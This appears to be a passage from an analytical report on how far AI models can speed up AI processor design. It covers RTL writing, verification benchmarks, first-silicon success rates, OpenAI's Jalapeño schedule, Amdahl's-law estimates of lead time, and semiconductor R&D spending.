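OpenAI also said that the project achieved in less than five months what would normally take about a year. This comparison depends on an estimate of what AMD's engineers would have done without the models. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reported it only as an allegation. If the comparison is right, the time saved may matter more than the 14 percent improvement, because engineers would complete more than two rounds of improvement in the time that one takes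 now.

Much of what Nvidia has described in public is older and more modest. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* summarises a conversation on stage in March 2026, in which Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, discussed the company's methods with Google's Jeff Dean. Besides the programs for drawing cells and designing adders, Dally described two language models, ChipNeMo and BugNeMo, which Nvidia trained on its internal documents and the RTL of every GPU it had made. According to a 2023 paper, engineers can use them to answer questions about the hardware, write short pieces of code and summarise bug reports. On many chip design tasks they matched or beat a general model five times their size, which suggests that private data is very useful.

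Dally said he would like to tell an AI model to design a new GPU and then go skiing for a couple of days while it worked, but he called this a distant goal. His opinion deserves a lot of weight because he leads about 300 researchers at a company that would profit if people believed the opposite. However, he said this nine months ago, and models have improved a great deal since. But his main examples date from 2021 to 2023, so even a company with excellent engineers and nearly unlimited computing power may take years to turn a research result into routine practice.

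The design tool companies have announced much more ambitious products. Cadence bought the start-up ChipStack in November 2025 and released its first product from the purchase in February 2026. In April it added agents for analogue design, layout and signoff, and coordinating the other agents, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Cadence unveils Autonomous Virtual Engineer for chip design*. At the Computex trade show a few months later, Cadence announced what it called the industry's first fully autonomous AI design engineer.

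Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* reports that each Nvidia engineer will use the agents to run hundreds of simulations, which is a narrower use than the title suggests. This could save a lot of time, since Nvidia's engineers already run millions of tests a year. But running tests automatically is a small part of designing a processor, and the announcement describes only a plan.

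Synopsys and OpenAI are training a model called GPT-Synopsys to use design software as a professional engineer would. More practice on timing reports should make the model less likely to treat a circuit as a list of instructions, which is one of the weaknesses that Verkor found. The companies have announced the project but have not yet reported a measured improvement.

Companies that sell chip design software have a financial reason to favour agents. An agent that tries hundreds of versions of a circuit runs the software far more often than an engineer does, so a chip company might spend less on salaries and more on licences and computing. Krishna and colleagues expect agents to weaken the software companies' position instead, because an agent can learn a competing tool more easily than a team of engineers can.

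### How far the first premise holds

The evidence is weakest for specification and architecture. Verkor's agent chose well between two kinds of pipeline, but people had already decided what sort of processor to build and how to measure success. An architect planning an AI processor has to guess which models customers will run in three years, and no simulator can quickly score that guess. People may guess wrong too, so AI does not need to be perfect to be useful, but nobody has shown that an agent can take over the decision.

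Agents have come furthest in writing RTL. They can write small blocks from a precise specification, and AMD's use of OpenAI's models shows that they can improve blocks that experts have already worked on. On large blocks that store a lot of data, they succeed some of the time and leave faults that ordinary tests miss. Companies reuse or license most of the RTL in a large chip, which limits how much agents would have to write. But the new RTL tends to be what distinguishes one company's chip from another's, and the models have the fewest examples of it.

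In physical design, conventional software already does most of the placement and wiring, so agents mainly replace the engineers who run it and interpret its reports. Agents can do this for small circuits, but the public demonstrations are much simpler than designing a processor with 320 billion transistors under a foundry's confidential rules while different teams change its blocks at the same time. Signoff will probably be especially difficult for agents that struggle to work out how one stage affects another.

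The premise is therefore true of many individual tasks but not yet of most design work. That could change within a few years, given how much models have improved in 2026 alone. How soon depends heavily on verification, because a company can hand over only as much work as it can check. For now the savings are likely to be moderate. If agents halved the cost of everything except software and verification, IBS's cost estimate for a 2 nm chip would fall by 18 percent. An equal saving across all semiconductor research would offset less than three years of the decline in research productivity.

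## Verification: checking a design before it is made

A software company can fix most bugs by releasing an update, but a bug in silicon is present in every chip made from the same masks. Unless firmware can work around it, the chipmaker needs a respin, with new masks and months of delay. *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fault found late can also lead to a product recall. A design agent that is usually right is therefore much less useful for chips than for software, unless somebody can find its mistakes before tape-out.

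### Why nobody can test every case

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, because each number can take 2^64 values. A billion computers, each testing a billion pairs a second, would need about ten trillion years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe.

Most circuits are harder to test than an adder because they have memory. An adder's output depends only on its current inputs, but a cache's response depends on what the processor stored earlier. A block with 1,000 bits of storage has up to 2^1000 possible states, and a fault may appear only after one particular sequence of events. Verification engineers can test only a tiny fraction of the cases, so they need good reasons to think the rest would work too.

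### What each method can miss

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulation is still the main method of verification. Engineers write a test bench, a program that supplies inputs to the simulated design and checks its outputs. Many use the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), a standard way of building test benches from reusable parts. Engineers also set coverage targets for the tests, for example to run every line of the RTL and produce every listed combination of events.

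Coverage shows that the tests reached a part of the design, but not that they would have noticed a fault there. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buffer that wrongly drops an item if it matches the one before. Random tests could run every line of the buffer's code without revealing the fault, because two random 64-bit values in a row almost never match. To catch it, someone has to think of sending the same value twice in a row.

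With formal proof, engineers don't have to choose inputs. They write assertions, precise statements such as "every request gets an answer within eight clock cycles", and a solver searches mathematically for any sequence of events that would violate them. On large designs the solver often runs out of time, because the number of possible states grows so quickly. A proof also covers only what the engineers wrote down. If they accidentally include an assumption that requests never arrive, the solver will prove the assertion about answering requests even if the design never answers one.

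Equivalence checking is also a type of formal proof. It compares two versions of a design, but it can't show that the first version was right. This helps explain why AI has made faster progress in improving commercial circuits than in creating them. When OpenAI's models rewrote AMD's RTL, the old RTL served as a complete definition of correct behaviour, which a new block doesn't have.

Emulators can expose faults in how hardware and software work together, but only those the software triggers. They imitate the chip's logic rather than its heat, voltage or analogue behaviour.

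The first manufactured chips show all the physical effects and run at full speed. A 2 GHz chip completes as many clock cycles in one second as a 1 MHz emulator does in 33 minutes. But engineers can observe only a few of the signals inside a real chip, which makes the cause of a failure hard to find, and the company has already paid for the masks.

A chip can pass all the earlier checks and still fail. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* attributes such failures to interactions between parts that different teams checked separately. For example, the power team might assume that a memory block can sleep when idle, while the firmware team assumes that it always responds immediately. Each team's tests would pass, and the conflict might appear only when engineers turned on the finished chip.

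### How often the first chip works

The best-known data on verification come from a survey that Siemens, which sells verification software, now runs every two years with the Wilson Research Group. It began in 2007 and follows the model of two surveys that another firm ran in 2002 and 2004. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports the newest edition, in which 604 participants (320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs) answered questions about their most important current design. Verification took about half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule.

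Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, published in September, reports that only 5 percent of participants working on custom chips had first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough for production. The figure had been about 30 percent for most of the previous two decades. The table also includes results for 2020 from Siemens (2021), for 2022 from Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, and for 2024 from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* and the 2026 study.

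| Edition | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | "most" |

The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Siemens changed how it recruits survey participants. Up to 2022 it found them through industry lists, including the membership of its own training site. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that a commercial sample provider has recruited them since 2024, and warns against direct comparison across the change. But Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* describes the 2024 sample as drawn from industry lists.

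The change in recruitment can't explain the latest fall, from 14 to 5 percent, because Siemens recruited participants the same way in both years. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because with 320 participants the margin of error on the 5 percent is only two or three percentage points. But more of the participants in 2026 worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are unusually hard to verify, and many of the 2024 participants skipped some questions.

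A respin also doesn't always mean something went wrong. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. A company that expects to make a second version may tape out early to learn from real silicon. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in first-silicon success has been especially steep among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that have started to design their own chips. Inexperience may also explain part of the decline.

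Faults in a chip's logic remain a major cause of respins. In the 2022 edition, they accounted for about half of failures, according to the trade site SemiWiki. Participants in 2026 also blamed firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. These problems are harder to assign to one team, and better RTL would prevent only some of them.

Estimates of how much work verification takes vary widely. Zheng and colleagues report from the 2024 edition that the average project had over 14 verification engineers at its peak and about 12 designers, who spent half their time on verification. Verification therefore took about three-quarters of the two groups' combined time. But it makes up only 21 percent of IBS's cost estimate for a 2 nm chip, or 37 percent without software. The difference may be partly due to whether the estimate counts designers' debugging of their own work. If the survey's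 figure of half of project time is right, an AI system that did everything except verification instantly would at most double the speed of a project.

### What AI can already check

AI is already common in verification. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 percent of participants in the 2026 survey said they used it beyond pilot projects, although only 9.0 percent had integrated it broadly. The main uses were finding the causes of failures, writing tests and test benches, and analysing coverage. The benefits participants reported most often were higher productivity and faster debugging. Their main difficulties were connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data and trusting the results, rather than cost.

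The survey defined AI broadly enough to include older machine-learning methods, so the 82.8 percent doesn't show how many teams use language models. First-silicon success fell while these teams were using AI. Chips also became more complex, so the decline isn't evidence that AI made things worse, but any benefit has so far been too small to reverse the trend.

The potential savings in labour are large. *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026) estimates that a test bench for a moderately complex bridge, a block that connects different communication systems on a chip, takes 3,000 to 8,000 lines of code and 40 to 100 hours of an engineer's time. At the ITRS's 2001 cost of about $457,000 per designer-year, that would be roughly $9,000 to $23,000. *HAVEN* (2026) describes a system that takes the standard parts of a test bench from templates and uses a language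 model for the rest. It built test benches for 19 designs at an average of 37 cents each in model fees. On nine of the designs, its tests reached 91 percent of the code on average.

But coverage of 91 percent is a weak measure of how many bugs the tests would catch. Qian and colleagues measured bug detection directly with 95 tasks, for designs of 142 to 22,722 lines. The agent received a specification and a list of the design's connections, but not the RTL. It had to list the features to check, plan the tests and write a complete test bench, and it could run simulations along the way. To succeed, the test bench had to accept the correct design, predict its outputs exactly with a reference model, exercise enough of its code and detect faults in altered versions. Experts had prepared ten altered versions for each task, each with a mistake that an engineer might make.

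The best agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 20 of the 95 tasks, or 21 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 16. Agents often missed bugs despite high coverage, and many failures began with an incomplete list of features. If the list omits the requirement that a buffer accept repeated values, the agent will not test for it, however well it writes code. Stronger models have come out since, and the success rate will probably rise quickly, but an agent at this level still needs an engineer to check its work.

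AI-written assertions have also caught few bugs. Wu and colleagues had six models, all from 2025, write assertions from the specifications of 83 designs. Between 78 and 95 percent of the models' output was valid code. They then tested the assertions on 20 faulty versions of each design. Assertions from a single run caught 5 to 12 percent of the faults, depending on the model, and combining three runs raised the best result to 18.5 percent.

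The main weakness was that many assertions were true but shallow. Those written by the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, were connected to about 66 percent of the design's logic, but their proofs depended on only 23 percent of it. For example, an assertion that only one of several signals is on at a time may be connected to a large circuit without checking whether the circuit turns on the right one. These models are now about a year old, so the exact percentages are out of date, but Qian and colleagues' newer results for test benches show the same gap between valid and useful output.

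When a model reviews RTL directly, it tends to make the opposite mistake. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that twelve models rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. If 10 of 100 blocks are faulty, a reviewer that catches all 10 but also rejects 30 percent of the correct ones would raise 37 alarms, 27 of them false. Engineers would have to investigate every alarm, and might start ignoring them. Models raised fewer false alarms when they reasoned before giving a verdict, so part of the problem may be easy to fix. They also did better on planted bugs than on real ones, so other tests that use planted bugs may overstate how well models perform.

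### When the same agent writes the design and the tests

Suppose a specification requires a buffer to give a warning when four spaces are left. An agent misreads this and writes RTL that gives the warning when the buffer holds four items. If the same agent writes the reference model, it will probably make the same mistake there. The RTL and the reference model will then match in every simulation. Coverage can still reach 100 percent, and a solver can prove an assertion that contains the same error.

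Zheng and colleagues warn about a similar problem, in which a model derives an assertion from faulty RTL and a solver then proves it against the same RTL. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 faulty RTL along with the specification. Seeing the RTL helped the model find the bugs in some designs, but it did much worse on two larger ones, apparently because it followed the code instead of the specification.

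Chip companies usually reduce this risk by having different people write the design and the tests. If each of them independently misreads 5 percent of the requirements, both will misread only about one requirement in 400. If two AI agents run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, both will misread one in 20.

Qian and colleagues hid the RTL from the agent that writes the tests. This stops the agent from copying errors in the code, but it could still misread the specification in the same way as the code's author. Using another developer's model to write the tests might help more, although models trained on similar text could still share some misunderstandings. It may be better to have an engineer review the agent's list of requirements, which is much shorter than the code.

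Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but misunderstandings of the specification may disappear more slowly than coding errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) sorted models' failures on short exercises into those caused by poor knowledge of RTL and those caused by misreading the specification. Larger models and training on RTL reduced the knowledge errors, but misreading remained the main obstacle.

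AI can also increase the total amount of verification needed by making design cheaper. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people to match. Agents could raise the number of chips much further. Rejected versions of a circuit need only quick checks, but every manufactured chip needs full verification. If a company designs five chips where it used to design one, AI has to cut the verification work per chip by 80 percent to keep the total constant.

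### Cheaper proofs

Proofs let people rely on an AI's work without trusting the AI, because a small program can check every step of a proof, whether a person or a model wrote it. But verification has taken a lot of labor. The seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years to verify.

That cost now appears to be falling quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* predicts that AI will make formal verification practical for non-experts.

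Some of this should carry over to hardware. Solvers already prove many assertions automatically, but on large designs engineers have to help by breaking the problem into smaller facts, such as that a counter never exceeds the length of a queue. The solver then uses these facts to prove the main result. Finding the right ones takes mathematical skill and many attempts, and AI models are now capable of both. They could extend proof from a few critical blocks to much more of a chip.

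However, correctness was easier to define for the software libraries than it is for most chip designs. "No memory errors" means nearly the same thing for every program, so nobody had to write a new definition for each library. A few hardware properties are similarly general, such as that a design never gets permanently stuck, but most requirements are specific to the chip. Processors that use an existing instruction set have the clearest definitions of correctness, and arithmetic units also have clear ones. The parts of an AI processor that manage memory, power and communication between dies usually don't. Proofs about RTL also don't cover heat or voltage.

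### Deciding what the chip should do

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more, because a chip proven to meet the wrong requirement will still do the wrong thing. Specification problems are already common. Schirrmeister told Semiconductor Engineering that 70 percent of respins were due to design errors caused by changes in the specification. Siemens' own account of the 2022 survey lists design errors and specification problems as separate causes, so the 70 percent may combine the two. But Siemens also notes that engineers and managers often complain about specifications that are incomplete, incorrect or still changing.

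Incomplete specifications are the easiest of these for AI to improve. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, said that within two or three weeks of joining a project, his team routinely finds faults in how the design handles errors, because the designers ran out of time to think about error handling. Engineers could use a language model to find cases that a specification doesn't cover, such as a reset halfway through a data transfer. Agents still leave gaps in their own lists of features, but they can help by finding even some of the cases that engineers missed.

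It is much harder to tell whether a complete and consistent specification describes the right chip. Suppose architects devote 10 percent of an AI processor's area to a unit that speeds up one operation. If AI developers stop using that operation before the chip reaches data centres, the area is wasted, even though the unit works as specified. AI can search far more proposed designs than people can, but it can simulate them running only AI models that already exist.

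Companies such as Google and OpenAI, which develop both models and chips, have an advantage here because they know more about what they will want to run. They still have to decide how much to risk on their own research plans, and whether a chip that is excellent for one kind of model is better than one that is fairly good for many. AI can inform these decisions, but there is no reference model to check them against. If a company could get from specification to working chip in one year instead of three, it would at least not have to predict more than one year ahead.

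## From finished design to chips in volume

After tape-out, a foundry still has to manufacture the chip, and engineers have to test it before a company can install it in large numbers. The second premise, that design takes up enough of the lead time for automating it to matter, depends on how long these steps take and whether anyone can shorten them.

Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* (2025) examines the steps that take a new GPU from tape-out to mass production on an existing manufacturing process. Negele concludes that chip companies could probably go faster, but only by spending more than currently makes economic sense. Physics therefore sets only part of the time after tape-out, and the rest depends on how much speed is worth to the customer.

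### The steps after tape-out

The foundry first needs masks. Light distorts such small features, so software alters the layout's shapes to make them print correctly. Machines then write the altered shapes onto the masks and inspect the masks. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large AI processor, puts the time from the first data preparation to finished masks at two to three months for the most advanced processes.

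Nvidia's cuLitho software runs the calculation on GPUs, and *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026) reports speed-ups of up to 57 times over the ordinary processors that mask makers have used. If the calculation took four weeks of a ten-week mask step, a 57-fold speed-up would cut it to about half a day, but the whole step would still take just over six weeks.

Wafer processing usually takes longer than mask making. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2021 industry estimate of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Wafers spend some of this time waiting for busy machines. Wang also cites a 2026 McKinsey analysis that links AI in factory operations to 3 to 5 percent higher equipment throughput in selected uses. But higher throughput on one machine doesn't necessarily finish a particular wafer sooner, because that wafer may be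 waiting for a different machine.

At these rates, making the masks and then the wafers would take about five to seven and a half months. A foundry can shorten this by starting on the lowest layers before the upper masks are ready, which may be partly why Wong and colleagues give only 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon. Packaging takes additional time. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) give dates that imply about six months between tape-out and the start of lab tests for OpenAI's first processor.

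When the first chips arrive, engineers check whether the design works at different voltages and temperatures and with real software. OpenAI had spent about three months on this when it published its first results. Later, the manufacturer tests every chip for defects, and machine learning can help choose which of these tests to skip. Wang describes a study at the chipmaker NXP, where each chip went through 41 to 164 tests. The study proposed dropping 42 to 74 percent of them for some products. This could make chips cheaper to test, but it would do little to produce the first working chip sooner.

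Most schedules must also allow for a respin, which can take about as long to make as the first version if it needs a full set of masks. Nvidia had to redesign part of its Blackwell processor after TSMC found a problem in the die that connects two GPUs. TechPowerUp reported that the new version needed another production test at TSMC and that large shipments were not expected until early 2025.

Wang argues that avoiding respins may save more time than speeding up any single step. If a respin adds six months and 95 percent of chips need one, the share suggested by Siemens' 2026 survey, the average delay is 5.7 months. Cutting that share to 50 percent through better verification would reduce the average delay to 3 months. AI that finds bugs before tape-out can therefore shorten the time after it. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because software engineers can work with the first version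 while the foundry makes the second.

The next step is qualification, which checks that the chips and the servers around them are reliable enough to install. @Scale's *The Need for Speed* (2025) describes how Meta takes new AI hardware through successive rounds of engineering, design and production validation. In 2022 Meta was struggling to deliver this hardware quickly despite having plenty of money, so organisation matters too.

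Finally, the company increases production, but only as fast as its suppliers provide wafers, memory and packaging, all of which are scarce.

### What it would cost to go faster

Customers can already pay the foundry for priority, but a priority wafer makes other wafers wait, so this can't speed up everyone's chips.

A company could also start volume production before it finishes testing. Suppose it orders $1 billion of wafers early to save three months, and there is a 30 percent chance that tests will find a fault that makes the wafers useless. The expected loss is $300 million, so ordering early makes sense only if each month saved is worth more than $100 million. This would be reckless for a small chip company, but it could be a good deal for a company with many customers waiting for AI processors, and a better one as the value of AI computing rises. Similar reasoning applies to making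 two versions of a chip at once in case one fails.

Architects can also choose designs that are quicker to manufacture. *ZettaLith* proposes repeating one regular structure across a large area, which simplifies the mask calculations and lets the processor tolerate the many defects of a new manufacturing process. The paper estimates that this would bring chips to market 12 to 18 months earlier than a conventional design would. Nobody has built the processor, so the estimate is speculative. But an AI system that could redesign a whole chip cheaply would make such designs easier to explore.

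Companies already differ in how quickly they get from tape-out to shipping or deploying chips. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia taped out its Rubin processor in October 2025 and was starting to ship systems to customers in August 2026, ten months later. OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025 and planned its first deployment for the end of 2026, 13 months later. Nvidia has done this many times before and is one of TSMC's most important customers, so some of the difference may come from advantages that a newcomer can't quickly buy.

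### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best-documented case of a company using its own AI models to help design an advanced AI processor. The chip runs trained models but is not meant for training new ones. Broadcom co-designed it and contributed expertise in turning a design into silicon, while Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that developing the chip had taken nine months from initial design to tape-out, though the announcement's summary less accurately says "from design to production". OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. Both counts end with the tape-out in November 2025, so the nine months must have begun around February 2025.

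How impressive the result looks depends on the starting point. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* says that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is considered fast for a leading AI processor. The hiring period probably included much of the concept work, so 16 months may be the fairer figure to compare with that range, and it is two to eight months shorter. The nine-month figure may be a better guide to later generations, because OpenAI already has a team for them.

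*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models explored ways of implementing the design, shortened the cycle of changing, measuring and checking it, and improved the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI had reduced the area of the chip's vector units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, by 8 percent and that of its matrix engine by 10 percent. OpenAI later gave these figures as 13 and 10 percent.

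It is hard to say how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, and it had no older products to stay compatible with. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI accelerates chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and an exceptionally good team. According to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on the company's podcast that AI had saved weeks and produced large reductions in chip area, but that human designers could have found all the optimisations themselves.

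If Brockman is right, AI caused only a small part of the difference between Jalapeño and an ordinary project. But the design used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far better. The second-generation chip will be a more useful test of how much AI can shorten a design schedule.

AI seems to have made a larger difference after tape-out. A new processor needs its own low-level programs, called kernels, before it can run a model efficiently. OpenAI used its Codex programming agent to get three models that weren't in its original plan running well within two months. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts. OpenAI also had a simulator that predicted the chip's speed to within 5 percent, so engineers could test ideas without using the scarce early chips.

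| Date | What happened or is planned | Months from tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team | −16 |
| About February 2025 | Initial design begins, by OpenAI's count | −9 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 |
| About May 2026 | Tests on real chips begin | 6 |
| June 2026 | Samples run AI models at the target speed and power | 7 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes measurements; a second version is in the factory | 9 |
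| End of 2026 | First deployment planned | 13 |
| End of 2027 | Most of the output expected | 25 |

The measurements in August were very good for a first chip. On three openly available models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's lab, although OpenAI supplied the figures. They consider Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Jalapeño still did more work per watt than Rubin and cost about the same per unit of output.

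However, Jalapeño will not be available in volume until about 16 months after those measurements. Epoch AI measured a 49 percent annual improvement in performance per dollar. If performance per watt improves as fast, the best competing chips will do about 1.7 times as much work per watt by then, which would cancel most of Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell. Jalapeño's second version should recover some of that lead, since it does about 25 percent more work per watt than the first.

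In August, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production. Shan and colleagues reported that OpenAI would collect reliability data with data-centre partners until January. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reported that OpenAI expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. At the end of September, Roach (2026) reported in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* that the company would keep the chips for itself for a long time. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have announced that deployment has begun.

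### How much time can faster design save?

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. Amdahl's law, as engineers now call it, is usually written as

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)*

where p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If design takes half the lead time, making it twice as fast gives an overall speed-up of 1.33. Making it instant gives a speed-up of 2, because the other half remains.

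To apply this to AI processors, we assume that design normally takes 24 months. That is at the top of Futurum's range for a fast project and towards the lower end of Sequoia Capital's range of 18 to 36 months. On Jalapeño's schedule, first deployment comes 13 months after tape-out and volume comes 25 months after tape-out.

| Design time | Lead time to first deployment | Speed-up | Lead time to volume | Speed-up |
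|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months (assumed) | 37 months | – | 49 months | – |
| 16 months | 29 months | 1.3 | 41 months | 1.2 |
| 9 months | 22 months | 1.7 | 34 months | 1.4 |
| Instant | 13 months | 2.8 | 25 months | 2.0 |

So even a perfect design AI could at most halve the time to volume and cut the time to first deployment by a little under two-thirds. Reducing design time from 24 months to 9 would save 15 months. Eliminating the remaining 9 would save less, even though it would require an AI system that does the whole job without any delay.

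The maximum speed-up depends on the assumed design time. If design normally takes 18 months, instant design would make chips reach volume 1.7 times as fast and first deployment 2.4 times as fast. If it takes 36 months, the figures are 2.4 and 3.8. Slow projects have more to gain, so AI could help inexperienced companies catch up even if it helps the leaders less.

First deployment is the better endpoint for judging how soon a design can do useful work and its designers can learn from it, while volume matters more for estimating the total amount of computing. The 25-month figure is less certain because it is a production schedule that could still change, and because it partly reflects how many wafers and memory stacks OpenAI could obtain rather than how long a chip takes to make.

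Wang made a similar calculation with more stages. He assumed that specification, design, verification and physical checks take 70 percent of the time to a qualified chip, manufacturing 20 percent, and tests on the finished chip 10 percent. He then assumed a speed-up for each stage and added 3 percent for checking the AI's work. In his middle scenario, design becomes four times faster and verification twice as fast, but the whole project becomes only 1.47 times faster. The overall speed-up is 1.16 times in his cautious scenario and 2.00 times in his optimistic one. Wang made up the inputs to illustrate the calculation, so they are not forecasts. But his 30 percent for the time after tape-out is close to the 35 percent (13 of 37 months) above.

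The later steps may not be as fixed as these calculations assume. If OpenAI combined a nine-month design with the ten months that Nvidia needed for Rubin, the lead time to first deployment would fall from 37 months to 19. Fewer respins and the extra spending that Negele describes would shorten it further. But large savings would have to come from both before and after tape-out, and the savings after tape-out depend much less on how well AI can design circuits.

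### Launching chips more often

A believer in fast progress could reply that how often new generations arrive matters more than how long each one takes, because companies work on several at once. In August 2026, OpenAI had not yet installed its first generation of chips, but the second was "deep in development" and the third was taking shape.

Faster design makes it much cheaper to launch chips more often. If each design takes 24 months, a company needs two teams working in turn to launch a chip every year. If it takes nine months, one team is enough, and two teams could launch a chip every four and a half months. The foundry would still take as long to process each design, but it can process many at once if it has the capacity.

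Launching chips more often doesn't necessarily make them improve faster. A company whose chips improve by 49 percent once a year makes the same progress as one whose chips improve by 22 percent every six months. More frequent launches help because a good idea spends less time waiting for the next design to start, on average three months with half-yearly launches instead of six with yearly ones. But the company gains those three months only once. Each launch also needs its own masks, tests and software, so very frequent launches may not pay even if design is free.

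Overlap between generations also limits how much engineers can learn from one chip before designing the next. Suppose a company starts a new chip every year, with 24 months of design and 13 months from tape-out to deployment. When it deploys the first chip in month 37, it has already taped out the second and is halfway through designing the third. The fourth is the earliest chip that engineers can design almost entirely with experience from the first in use. If design takes nine months, the company deploys the first chip in month 22, and engineers can use that experience from the start of the third. Even with instant design, the third would be the earliest to benefit on this yearly schedule, because the second would tape out in month 12, one month before the first reached data centres. Engineers learn some things sooner from lab tests, as OpenAI did when it improved the second version of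 Jalapeño.

The stronger argument for faster design is that architects would have to predict AI workloads only 22 months ahead if design takes nine months, instead of 37 months ahead if it takes 24. Uncertainty about workloads influenced OpenAI's design of Jalapeño. A language model first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generates its answer, which depends more on fast memory. Separate chips for the two jobs can be more efficient if the balance between them stays the same. But the balance has changed considerably as chatbots have given way to reasoning models and agents, so OpenAI chose one kind of chip that does both well. With a shorter lead time, a company could risk a more specialised design.

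Nobody has measured how much this flexibility is worth. As a rough guide, a chip based on knowledge 15 months more recent might be up to 15 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, that is a gain of about 1.6 times. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because part of the yearly improvement comes from better manufacturing processes, which faster design does not make available any sooner. The gain would also happen only once, because repeating it would require saving another 15 months, and only nine months of design remain.

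The second premise therefore holds for companies that want better chips sooner. Design probably takes about half of the lead time to volume and two-thirds of the time to first deployment, so cutting it to nine months would shorten both noticeably even if nothing else changed. The premise is much weaker support for a loop that keeps getting faster, because at Jalapeño's pace, a chip that an AI system designed in an afternoon would still need more than a year to reach its first data centre and about two years to reach volume.

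## Process and equipment research

Bloom and colleagues measured a decline in the productivity of research behind transistor density, which depends mainly on new process nodes and machines rather than on chip design. The third premise is that design is a large enough part of the research behind hardware progress. Whether that is true therefore depends on whether progress means denser chips or chips that do more useful work.

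### Where the research money goes

In a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues divided the industry's 2019 research spending by activity.

| Activity | Share of R&D |
|---|---|
| Chip design | 53% |
| Basic research, by companies, universities and governments | 15–20% |
| Wafer fabrication | 13% |
| Manufacturing equipment | 9% |
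| EDA software and licensed design blocks | 3% |
| Assembly, packaging and testing | 3% |
| Materials | 1% |

Elsewhere they put design at 65 percent. The two figures agree if the 65 percent leaves out basic research, because the other activities add up to 82 percent and 53 is about 65 percent of 82. The split is approximate because memory makers and Intel both design and manufacture chips. Intel spent $16.5 billion on research in 2024, according to the ranking that TechSpot reported, and outsiders can only estimate how much of that went into new processes.

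Recent company accounts give a rough check on design's share of R&D. NVIDIA (2026) reported R&D spending of $18.5 billion for the year to January 2026, up 43 percent from the year before. TSMC spent NT$246 billion in 2025, or about $8 billion, up 21 percent. ASML's *Q4 2025 and full-year financial results* (2026) put its R&D at €4.7 billion, or just over $5 billion. Nvidia accounts for nearly 60 percent of the three companies' total, which is close to design's share in 2019. But Nvidia's budget also pays for software and networking, and three companies are a small sample.

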